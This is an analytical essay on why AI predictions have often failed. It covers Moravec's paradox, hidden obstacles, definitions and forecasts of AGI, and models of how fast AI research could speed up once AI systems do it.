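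Chess later became a poor example for him. Programmers kept the basic approach, a book of openings plus a search through possible moves, and after thirty years of faster computers and better programs it beat the world champion. An early approach can eventually reach the goal, but its first successes don't show how much work remains.

Dreyfus took up Bar-Hillel's term. Mitchell reprints a comparison by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, in which the first monkey to climb a tree claims progress towards landing on the moon. In 2012 Dreyfus went further and wrote that there was no reason to think AI was getting any closer to its goal. That claim is too strong, because if early success is weak evidence of how much distance remains, it can't show that the distance is enormous either.

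### Names and tests that promise too much

In 1976 Drew McDermott, who later helped discover the Yale shooting problem, criticised what he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needs to prove, and may fool himself as well as others. McDermott advised naming the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it understands something. *Truly Part of You*, an essay in the Sequences, gives another example from his paper. A program that stores "happiness is a state of mind" appears to know something about happiness, but "happiness is a G1073" looks much less impressive.

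The same renaming weakens several claims in the table. Without the words "human parity", Microsoft's 2018 translation claim is that crowd workers gave similar scores to single sentences from two sources. Without its title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* reports that a penalty helped on two sets of tasks. Renaming does not weaken other results. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that passed independent checkers would be just as good if the program that found it were called G0034.

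Mitchell points out that researchers also name tests after the skills they hope to measure. When machines beat people's scores on question-answering tests, headlines said that computers were getting better than humans at reading. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman 2021) describes a 2017 study in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang automatically added misleading text to the passages in one such test, SQuAD. The added text didn't fool people, but the score of the best system they studied fell from 81 out of 100 to 39.

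Chess is the oldest case of using a test as a proxy for an ability. According to a history of the field quoted in Muehlhauser (2016), AI's founders believed that whoever got to the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellect. That belief makes Simon and Newell's chess forecast look much more important than it turned out to be, because Deep Blue won its match but could do almost nothing else. The designers of the Winograd schemas made a similar assumption about interpreting pronouns.

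### Hard for people, easy for machines

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perception and movement. This is known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that seeing and moving feel effortless to people because evolution has had about a billion years to improve them, while abstract thought feels hard because it is recent and people aren't yet good at it.

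Armstrong and colleagues think the Dartmouth founders trusted their own sense of what was difficult. Computers were already doing calculations that only very skilled people could do, so the founders had no particular reason to expect that an ordinary English sentence would be harder. The same intuition probably misled Dostert about translation and Simon about machines doing "any work". Researchers kept making this mistake after the paradox became famous. In 2016 AI researchers expected machines to fold laundry as well as the best people by about 2021, and to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, machines wrote the programs in 2021 but still couldn't fold the laundry when the magazine checked.

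But selection may explain much of the paradox. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay from January 2026, argues that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Suppose there are 400 tasks, 100 for each combination of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, so that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as measuring the brightness of a picture, or too hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Without those, the remaining 200 tasks are all either easy for people and hard for machines or the reverse.

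The essay also gives a good counterexample to the paradox in object recognition, which people cited as a typical case until neural networks suddenly became good at it around 2012. The essay suggests that reasoning is limited partly by a lack of quick, accurate feedback on whether an argument is good. This explanation fits the later record better than Moravec's evolutionary one, since models went on to prove famous theorems while still mishandling office tasks.

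Mitchell blames overconfidence in AI on four fallacies. Three are the first-step fallacy, wishful mnemonics and misjudged difficulty. The fourth is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, so that a machine could have it without a body. Newell and Simon held that a system for manipulating symbols has everything it needs for general intelligence, and Simon's forecast that machines would do "any work" relies on a similar assumption. Mitchell cites psychological evidence that even people's abstract concepts draw on bodily experience.

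Of the four fallacies, this one explains the errors least well. Language models have no bodies, yet they learned a great deal of everyday knowledge from text. One of Mitchell's own examples of the fallacy is a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton that has held up well. He said that understanding documents as people do would probably take trillions of connections, that networks then had only billions, and that hardware engineers would fix that. They largely did, and much larger networks turned out to be far better at reading. The lack of a body may still help explain why robots lag behind.

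### One obstacle behind another

Progress can also stop because something else was in the way all along. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar distinguish three limits on a learning system: what it can represent, whether training can find the right settings in a reasonable time, and whether there is enough data. They argue that early AI faced several of these at once. In the simplest version of this idea, performance depends on the tightest limit:

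$$\text{performance} = \min(r,\ c,\ d)$$

Here $r$ stands for representation, $c$ for computation and $d$ for data. With $r = 10$, $c = 12$ and $d = 15$, performance is 10. An engineer who makes $r$ ten times as large has removed the obstacle everyone was talking about, but performance rises only to 12, because it is now limited by $c$, which nobody had much reason to worry about before.

Neural networks went through roughly this sequence. A second layer removed the limit that Minsky and Papert had proved. But in 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that deciding whether a network with just two hidden units can fit a given set of examples is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The result covers only the worst cases, and gradient descent often does well in practice, but the proof shows that a network may be able to represent a solution that nobody can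 find. In the table, Kaiming He and colleagues could see the remaining problem with training deep networks only because the gradients no longer vanished. Lenat expected a million facts to be enough, and they weren't. Hidden obstacles are most dangerous for last-obstacle claims such as Altman's.

### Money and publicity

Researchers also have a financial incentive to exaggerate. According to Muehlhauser, Patrick Winston of MIT told Fortune in 1982 that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when AI funding was hard to get. The exaggeration continued even as the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1984, McDermott and other senior researchers warned that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", which began about five years later.

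Competition between companies probably has a similar effect today. A company whose head says a problem will take ten years may lose investors and staff to one whose head says two. Musk, Suleyman and Altman had such reasons to sound confident, though nobody can tell how much this influenced them. Moult had no product to sell, and his claim about proteins held up.

Some of the exaggeration comes from the people who report the claims. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot Shakey, its main subject, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The quotation is among the most famous failed predictions in AI, but it isn't in the table because it's too doubtful that he said it.

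Even a genuine quotation can make a researcher seem much rasher than he was if it is read alone. Simon first predicted in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work", but in the same passage he expected people to keep their greatest advantage in some manual work and in face-to-face services. In 1961 Claude Shannon said he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years, but on a panel that year he said that tasks such as translation might need a different type of computer from any that existed.

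### Errors in the other direction

Sceptics often judge a method by what it can do at its current size. The language model BERT, released in 2018, did slightly worse than chance on one version of the Winograd test. DeBERTa, a later model with nearly the same design, scored 96%. Shannon did better in 1963 because he took size into account. He noted that simulated nerve nets had at most a few thousand cells while the brain had billions. He didn't call the approach hopeless, but he expected nothing spectacular from it for a decade or two, which was about right.

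Researchers also keep reporting the failures of old models. Bowman randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analysed the weaknesses of language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and the median lag was nearly three years. That lag matters when models improve quickly. The misleading passages in Jia and Liang's test lowered models' scores by 61 points in 2017 and 31 in 2019. At that pace, anyone relying on three-year-old results would think the problem was 2.8 times as bad as it was.

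People may also redefine an ability once a machine has it. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes an experiment by the psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin that tested something close to this. About 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or trees, then rated how essential 20 traits are to being human. Those who read about AI gave higher ratings to traits that machines seem to lack, such as morality and personality. The psychologists had also expected them to give lower ratings to logic and language, but they did not. The experiment was about what makes people human, and AI researchers may judge machine intelligence differently. Redefinition can also be honest. The designers of the Winograd schemas, for example, had good evidence that passing their test took less common sense than they had thought.

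Finally, a model may fail because the testers didn't bring out what it can do. When a model succeeds, it clearly has the ability, at least for that task, but a failure could be the fault of the instructions, the tools or the memory it had. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that the test would bring it out 60% of the time if it does. After a failure, the probability is still

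$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 29\%$$

A model's failure on a test can depend heavily on its setup, though many people treat it as proof that the ability is missing. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 with a different memory setup.

### Does the table just collect famous failures?

The table consists largely of famous claims, which is why the range for the hit rate is so wide. It can show that well-informed people have been wrong in these ways, but not how often. Better-known collections have the same problem. Muehlhauser examined 65 published forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who had answered one blogger's questions. He suspects the collectors mostly found the forecasts that were easy for them to find.

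A better dataset would start from a random sample, such as one drawn from every paper and press release in a given year that calls a problem solved. The graders shouldn't know who made each claim, because people trust famous researchers even outside their field. The dataset would also have to avoid the problems described in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, which found little to learn from old forecasts because most were too vague, hardly any stated a probability, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with.

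Researchers can avoid much of this by setting the questions in advance. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned AI progress forecasts from the forecasting site Metaculus, on questions that would take from six months to more than six years to settle. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. Someone could do the same for each announcement by writing down, on the day it is made, which later result would show it to be wrong.

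The dataset would also have to be much larger. Researchers would need about 95 claims of each kind, or 380 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between hit rates of 40% and 60%. A single year of conference papers could easily supply enough mechanism and benchmark claims, but last-obstacle claims are much rarer, and there may not be 95 of them.

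## What does the record imply for forecasts of when AGI arrives?

Last-obstacle claims may be too rare to give a reliable hit rate, but most forecasts that AGI will come soon depend on one. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 has to believe either that nothing important is missing or that researchers can supply what is missing within two years. Another person can agree with them about every benchmark score and still expect AGI in 2060, usually because they believe that something important is missing and that nobody knows how to build it.

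### Six months per obstacle

In early 2023, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote that they could think of no obstacle to AGI that would last more than six months once people tried to remove it. They saw a significant chance of AGI within five years. They invited readers who knew of a major obstacle to say so, but asked them not to reveal what it was, which made the claim hard to refute in public.

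Even so, hallucination is a counterexample to the six-month claim, unless it is no obstacle to AGI. Conjecture's staff complained in the same text that language models constantly made things up and that nobody knew how to stop this at scale. AI companies had strong reasons to fix the problem, yet more than three years later two of the leading models were still guessing a lot. The five-year forecast runs until early 2028, but it will be hard to call wrong even then because it gives no number.

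One critic replied that AGI would not arrive for at least 20 years, and pointed to self-driving cars, which he thought were probably decades away. Three years later, Waymo was running driverless taxis in several cities.

Altman's January 2025 claim that OpenAI knew how to build AGI is also still unresolved. In the same post, he wrote that AI development had taken "many twists and turns" and that he expected more. That expectation is sensible, but it fits poorly with his claim.

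By September 2026 some people were claiming that AGI already existed. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived", and Marcus answered that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* agreed with Huang, using the consultancy's own 2025 definition, which requires a system to teach itself new skills. Forrester counted GPT-6 Astra as just passing, although the model lost whatever it had learned when the session ended. Someone who thinks learning has to last longer than that would conclude from the same facts that AGI had not arrived.

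### Ten abilities and a zero

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, tried to make such disputes easier to settle. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100:

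| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is another name for continual learning. The test questions include what the main conflict was in a film the user showed the model last weekend, and whether the model can format a balance sheet to the standard they discussed this week. Retrieval covers what a model already knows, and both models lost points on it for hallucinating. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture co-wrote the paper, so at least one person at the company came to regard hallucination as a barrier to AGI.

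The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two models. At that pace, a model would reach 100 in early 2029. But two points are poor evidence of a trend, and the total doesn't show that three of the ten abilities didn't improve, including long-term memory storage, which stayed at zero. A model with full marks for everything else and no long-term memory would score 90. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that such a model would have a kind of amnesia despite its high score, and recommend publishing all ten scores instead of only the total.

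Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) combines scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so that strength in one area can't make up for a zero in another. GPT-5 scored 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100 on four kinds of working memory. The ordinary average is 43.8, while the paper's geometric mean is 1.9. That seems too harsh, since a person who can't remember sounds has a serious gap but still has a working memory. A geometric mean can therefore make AGI look extremely far away, although an ordinary average makes it look closer than it is.

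The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved since then. On Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 ten months later. Newer models would do better on the Hendrycks test too, but it is unclear how much better they would do on long-term memory. Some now improve with practice by keeping notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues treat similar methods as workarounds that hide the weakness in memory.

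### One breakthrough away?

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) turn the definition, which Khoja co-wrote, into a forecast. They sort advances by whether they need only ordinary engineering, a "standard breakthrough" (such as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024), or a paradigm shift on the scale of the transformer. They conclude that continual learning needs one standard breakthrough and that ordinary engineering will probably be enough for everything else.

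Khoja and Hiscott have better evidence for some gaps than for others. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5, released 15 months later, scored 70.8%, while people scored 88.9%. That clear trend makes it reasonable to bet that ordinary engineering will close the gap. In another test, models had to judge whether the events in a video were physically possible. The best did only slightly better than chance, so Khoja and Hiscott had no trend to support their expectation that general progress would fix this too.

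They had even less evidence for continual learning. They quoted Amodei saying that there were "lots of ideas" close to existing ones, and pointed out that large companies were working on the problem, though companies had worked on hallucination too.

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Perfect scores in the other nine areas add up to only 90, so a model must earn more than half the points for long-term memory to pass 95. His forecast is therefore largely about continual learning. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

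Even a perfect score would leave many economic questions open, because the definition excludes physical skills and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, doesn't directly predict automation.

### The three quarters who doubted scaling

Many researchers thought that more than one breakthrough was missing. A 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) included a survey of 475 people. Teun van der Weij, an AI safety researcher, notes that 76% considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. He also notes that 67% of the respondents were academics and only 19% worked in companies. According to The Decoder, the report lists long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory of past events among the weaknesses of current systems.

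The 76% may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and other AI with a body, and 36% answered those in the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 170 people. The margin of error from chance alone would then be about seven points, which still leaves a clear majority with doubts. The larger worry is that people with strong opinions about AGI were probably more likely to answer.

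Sceptical experts can be wrong about obstacles too. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI claimed that an agent in the real world needs common sense that "can only come from interaction". Models have since acquired much of it from text and pictures, at least for answering questions, but the claim may still hold for robots.

Most importantly, the survey question was about a method, not a date. Laboratories work on new methods as well as scaling up existing ones, so a respondent could doubt that scaling is enough and still expect somebody in 2027 to find what else is needed.

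### How long is the wait for a new paradigm?

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) makes this argument at length. Suppose that AGI does need something as new as the transformer, which researchers invented nine years earlier, in 2017. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which things last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If nothing marks 2026 as special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the last great advance and the next one. There is then a 25% chance that it falls in the final quarter of that interval, in which case at most three years remain. In general, if $T$ years have passed, the chance that the wait is shorter than $t$ years is

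$$P(\text{wait} < t) = \frac{t}{T+t}$$

For $T = 9$ this gives a 25% chance of a new paradigm within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within 16.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for another advance as important as the transformer, and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. The formula is a good answer to the claim that AGI must be far off because it needs a new idea, but it doesn't show that AGI is near. The result also depends on which advance the wait is counted from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes reasoning models in 2024, and counting from then would cut the median wait to two years.

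Alexander's other arguments don't depend on the formula. The field has far more researchers than before. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, mostly because companies had to build up their computing power, which they now have. If language models stop improving, laboratories will try the alternative proposals they already have, and he expects progress to resume after a few months. This last argument is the weakest, because it assumes one of those proposals works. Researchers were proposing solutions to catastrophic forgetting long before 2017, and most of those solutions did badly when other people tested them.

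### How far should a claim move a forecast?

Suppose a laboratory announces that it has solved continual learning. Let $G$ mean that the obstacle is gone and $C$ that the laboratory makes the claim. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the obstacle is gone after the claim:

$$P(G \mid C) = \frac{P(G)\,P(C \mid G)}{P(G)\,P(C \mid G) + P(\text{not } G)\,P(C \mid \text{not } G)}$$

The inputs from here on are illustrations, not estimates. Say that before the announcement there was a 20% chance that the obstacle was gone. The laboratory would make the claim 80% of the time if it were gone and 30% of the time if it weren't. Then

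$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.16}{0.40} = 40\%$$

The claim doubles the probability, but the obstacle is still more likely to be there than not. The answer depends mainly on the 30%, the false-alarm rate:

| Chance of the claim if the obstacle remains | Chance that the obstacle is gone, after the claim |
|---|---|
| 5% | 80% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 30% | 40% |
| 60% | 25% |
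| 80% | 20% |

In the last row, the laboratory is equally likely to make the claim whether or not the success is real, so the announcement carries no information. The other input, the chance that the laboratory announces a real success, matters much less. Increasing it from 80% to 100% raises the 40% only to 45%.

A claimant's past false alarms are therefore the most useful thing to know. The false-alarm rate isn't just 100% minus the hit rate, because it also depends on how often the claimant kept quiet while the obstacle remained. With the other inputs unchanged, the 44% hit rate among the famous claims would correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 25%. A higher rate seems right for last-obstacle claims, since neither of the two with a verdict held up.

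When three laboratories make the same claim, it is only slightly stronger evidence than when one does, because their leaders read the same papers, see similar results and compete for the same investors. If the claims were independent, two would raise the 20% to 64%, and three would raise it to 83%.

Even a believable claim moves a forecast of AGI less than people might expect. Suppose the chance of AGI within five years is 50% if continual learning is solved and 15% if it isn't. If a laboratory announces that it has solved continual learning, and this raises the probability that it is solved from 20% to 40%, the overall chance of AGI rises from $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.15 = 22\%$ to $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.15 = 29\%$. It can't rise above 50% however trustworthy the laboratory is, because something else may be missing.

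### Obstacles that nobody has seen yet

Engineers discovered that very deep networks trained badly only once gradients had stopped vanishing. A simple model shows how much such surprises matter. Start with one known obstacle, and suppose that removing an obstacle reveals another with probability $r$. The expected number still to remove, $E$, is the one in view plus, with probability $r$, the same expectation all over again:

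$$E = 1 + rE \quad\Rightarrow\quad E = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

That is 2 obstacles for $r = 0.5$ and 5 for $r = 0.8$. If each takes $\tau$ years on average, the expected wait is $\tau/(1-r)$. If researchers are also equally likely to solve the current obstacle in any month, the chance that all of them are gone within $t$ years is

$$1 - e^{-t(1-r)/\tau}$$

The table gives the expected wait, followed by the chance that it is over within four years, which from December 2026 means by the end of 2030:

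| Years per obstacle | No hidden obstacles | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year (98%) | 2 years (86%) | 5 years (55%) |
| 2 | 2 years (86%) | 4 years (63%) | 10 years (33%) |
| 5 | 5 years (55%) | 10 years (33%) | 25 years (15%) |

Someone who expects AGI after two years of work on continual learning falls in the left-hand column, perhaps unintentionally. Khoja was more careful. If his one breakthrough took two years on average, his two probabilities would correspond to values of $r$ between about 0.4 and 0.6, allowing for roughly one surprise.

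In this model, the expected wait doesn't shrink when one obstacle is overcome and another appears. A forecaster who always sees one obstacle ahead will give the same number of years every time. In early 2025 Hassabis said AGI was "probably a handful of years away", and Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes him saying in early 2026 that it "could arrive in 5 years". Two loosely worded remarks a year apart prove nothing, but a forecast that stayed equally far ahead for five years would suggest hidden obstacles.

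We can't estimate $r$ from history, because by most definitions AGI hasn't arrived, so the record contains no case of a last obstacle. Every obstacle that AI researchers have removed so far has left another one in the way of AGI, but that would be just as true on the day before AGI arrived, so it doesn't show that $r$ is close to 1.

### Is the model too pessimistic?

The model treats obstacles as a queue, while real laboratories work on many at once. If five known obstacles each take two years on average, removing them one after another takes ten years. If five teams start on the same day and work independently, the expected time until the last one finishes is

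$$2\left(1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac15\right) \approx 4.6 \text{ years}$$

This objection is strong for gaps that researchers can already see, such as those on Khoja and Hiscott's list, but much weaker for hidden obstacles, because nobody can assign a team to a problem that only appears once another is solved.

Obstacles also seem to fall faster than they used to. The last five landmarks on Alexander's list are from 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024, so the gaps between them are 43, 7, 5 and 2 years. If each obstacle takes a fraction $q$ of the time the previous one took, the expected wait becomes

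$$\frac{\tau}{1 - rq}$$

Suppose the first obstacle takes two years ($\tau = 2$), each obstacle has an 80% chance of revealing another ($r = 0.8$), and each takes 70% as long as the last ($q = 0.7$). The expected total is then about 4.5 years, compared with 10 if every obstacle took two years. Even if every obstacle revealed another, the total would be under seven years. But recent advances may look like landmarks only because they are recent, in which case the gaps between landmarks have shrunk less than they appear to have. Obstacles could also take longer over time if the easy problems are solved first. If each takes 10% longer than the last, the same formula gives almost 17 years.

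Larger models have sometimes removed several obstacles together. Language models became good at ambiguous pronouns, school essays and everyday physics without anyone building a separate solution for each. If every advance removes three obstacles from the sequence instead of one, the expected number of advances at $r = 0.8$ drops from 5 to $1/(1-0.8^3) \approx 2$. This may be the best reason for optimism, but it has a limit. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the score for long-term memory stayed at zero while most other abilities improved.

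Engineers can work around some obstacles without overcoming them. Deep Blue won at chess without human judgement, and AI systems may be able to learn a job well enough by keeping notes. Whether a workaround counts towards AGI depends on the definition. It might earn few points under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but an employer would care only about the work.

Todd's comparison showed that recent forecasts have mostly predicted progress later than it happened. Anyone who adds years to a forecast for hidden obstacles should therefore also subtract some for underestimating the pace. The two corrections needn't cancel out, because Todd mostly scored forecasts about tests and revenue. A forecast about a test is settled once a model passes, so forecasters had little reason to consider hidden obstacles that might remain afterward.

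### What optimists and sceptics can fairly conclude

Optimists can argue that a missing ability is a poor reason to rule out AGI within a few years. Models acquired several abilities that experts had said they would never get from text, and some began to learn from practice within months of a test on which they hadn't improved at all. Forecasts made by other methods have also moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s, and that expert surveys have also shifted earlier, though their date is still later than the others. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all these forecasters watched the same models improve.

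Sceptics can say that nobody has yet been right about which obstacle is the last one before AGI, and that none of the eight famous forecasts that have been judged came true on time. They can fairly ask anyone who gives a date how many unforeseen obstacles it allows for. But the record doesn't justify predicting a late date, because sceptics can't name the hidden obstacles either.

Someone unsure about both $r$ and the time per obstacle could reasonably hold almost any probability in the table. To put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 above about 90% or below about 10%, they would need further evidence, such as a model that learns a real job over six months, or several years without improvement from larger models.

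## What does the record imply for how fast AI will improve once it does AI research?

Estimates of how long obstacles last are based on research done by people. If AI systems take over that work, an obstacle that would have lasted two years might last only two months, and takeoff could be short even if many obstacles remain. But if AI can't do the slow part of the research, the research could remain almost as slow as before.

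### One insight or many obstacles

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson argued about takeoff on their shared blog. Yudkowsky thought a single project might find the last few insights it needed. Its AI could then improve its own design and go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. He pointed out that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans have reached the moon. Hanson replied that intelligence is a large collection of skills and knowledge, which many groups would build piece by piece, so no project would leap ahead of the rest of the world.

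In a related argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2018 that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will build a slightly worse one that transforms it slightly less. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent growth rates, a doubling takes more than 20 years, so even this "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history.

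Protein structure is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since AlphaFold 2 put one company far ahead of every rival within two years. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose sharply within months, but each jump was limited to one kind of task.

Self-driving cars and deep networks both look much more like what Hanson and Christiano describe. Waymo's cars improved steadily for years, without a leap. With deep networks, engineers found a second training problem only after they had stopped gradients from vanishing.

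Language models fit neither picture neatly. One design, the transformer, led to models that can write essays, interpret ambiguous pronouns and handle everyday physics, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected an insight to do. But this took more than five years and vast increases in computing power, partly because the transformer's advantage seems to grow with scale. Similarly, the discovery of reasoning models made progress more than twice as fast but caused no sudden jump to a new level. Epoch AI finds that since they appeared in September 2024, the best score on its capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason.

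### Why the last 10% matters most

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation leaves the rest as slow as it was. The same arithmetic applies to research. If AI takes over a share $p$ of the work and does it $s$ times as fast, the whole speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI does 90 days' worth of the work 100 times as fast. That part now takes 0.9 days and the rest still takes 10 days, so the whole project takes 10.9 days and is about 9 times as fast. If AI does 99 days' worth at the same speed, the project takes 1.99 days and is about 50 times as fast.

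| Share of the work that AI does | AI 10 times as fast | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

If AI does 90% of the work of AI research, 100 times as fast as people, the research goes 9.2 times as fast. Making the AI 1,000 times as fast as people raises that only to 9.9, while automating the last 10% at the original speed raises it to 100. Two forecasters can therefore agree about every benchmark and still disagree enormously about how fast AI will improve. A forecaster who is confident that AI will soon do the last 10% expects a decade of research to take five weeks, while one who doubts it expects 13 months. Confidence about the last 10% needs strong evidence, because "AI can now do all of AI research" is a last-obstacle claim, and no such claim has yet held up.

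The laboratories expect this problem too. OpenAI writes in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. In the 100-day example, the ten days of work that AI can't do go from 10% of the project's time to 92%. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

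The amount of code written is a poor measure of progress. After Anthropic reported that its code output had grown roughly eightfold, Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, argued that the company's research had sped up by much less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every project needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can only double the number of projects. In that case, much of the extra code is probably code that nobody would have bothered to write before.

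### Can more thinking replace experiments?

Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of the fast work can't make up for the slow work, but in real research it sometimes can. Training models to test ideas takes computing power, and a million AI researchers would have to share the same chips. They could, however, think harder about which experiments to run.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is high if one input can easily replace another. In a standard formula, with research labour $L$, computing power $C$ and equal weights for both, the rate of research is

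$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

If $\sigma$ is below 1, research hits a ceiling however much labour there is. These are the speed-ups when labour grows and computing power stays the same:

| $\sigma$ | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.91 | 7.7 | about 1,000 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
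| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI, think computing power for experiments could hold research back, which implies a low $\sigma$. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues more generally that an economy, like a chain, is limited by its weak links. If software accounts for 2% of all costs and becomes free, output rises by only about 2% as long as everything else stays as scarce.

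Tom Davidson and others who expect a faster takeoff reply that low estimates of $\sigma$ come mostly from ordinary industries, where a factory can't run without machines. AI researchers can run smaller experiments, stop bad ones early and write code that gets more out of each chip. But small experiments can miss methods whose benefits grow with scale.

Past data don't settle how easily labour can replace computing power, because the leading laboratories increased staff and computing power together. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate $\sigma$ from four laboratories' records. Labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in the other, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI models.

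OpenAI's researchers apparently think coding agents can substitute for some computing power. When surveyed about a hypothetical trade, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). But chips are scarce at OpenAI too. When the company restricted work on its Astra model in August, experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips within a week.

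### A doubling at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published more direct evidence from an investigation inside Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

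Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, because the growth of computing power had not sped up. That seems slightly too strong. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the ceiling in the table is exactly 2, so a true doubling would be hard to explain, but a speed-up of 1.3 would be easy to explain. We also can't use the doubling to distinguish between the less extreme views, because it would take 4 times the labour if $\sigma$ is 1 and 5.2 times if it is 0.71, and nobody can measure AI labour that precisely. Davidson agrees that computing power could still become a bottleneck later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the argument.

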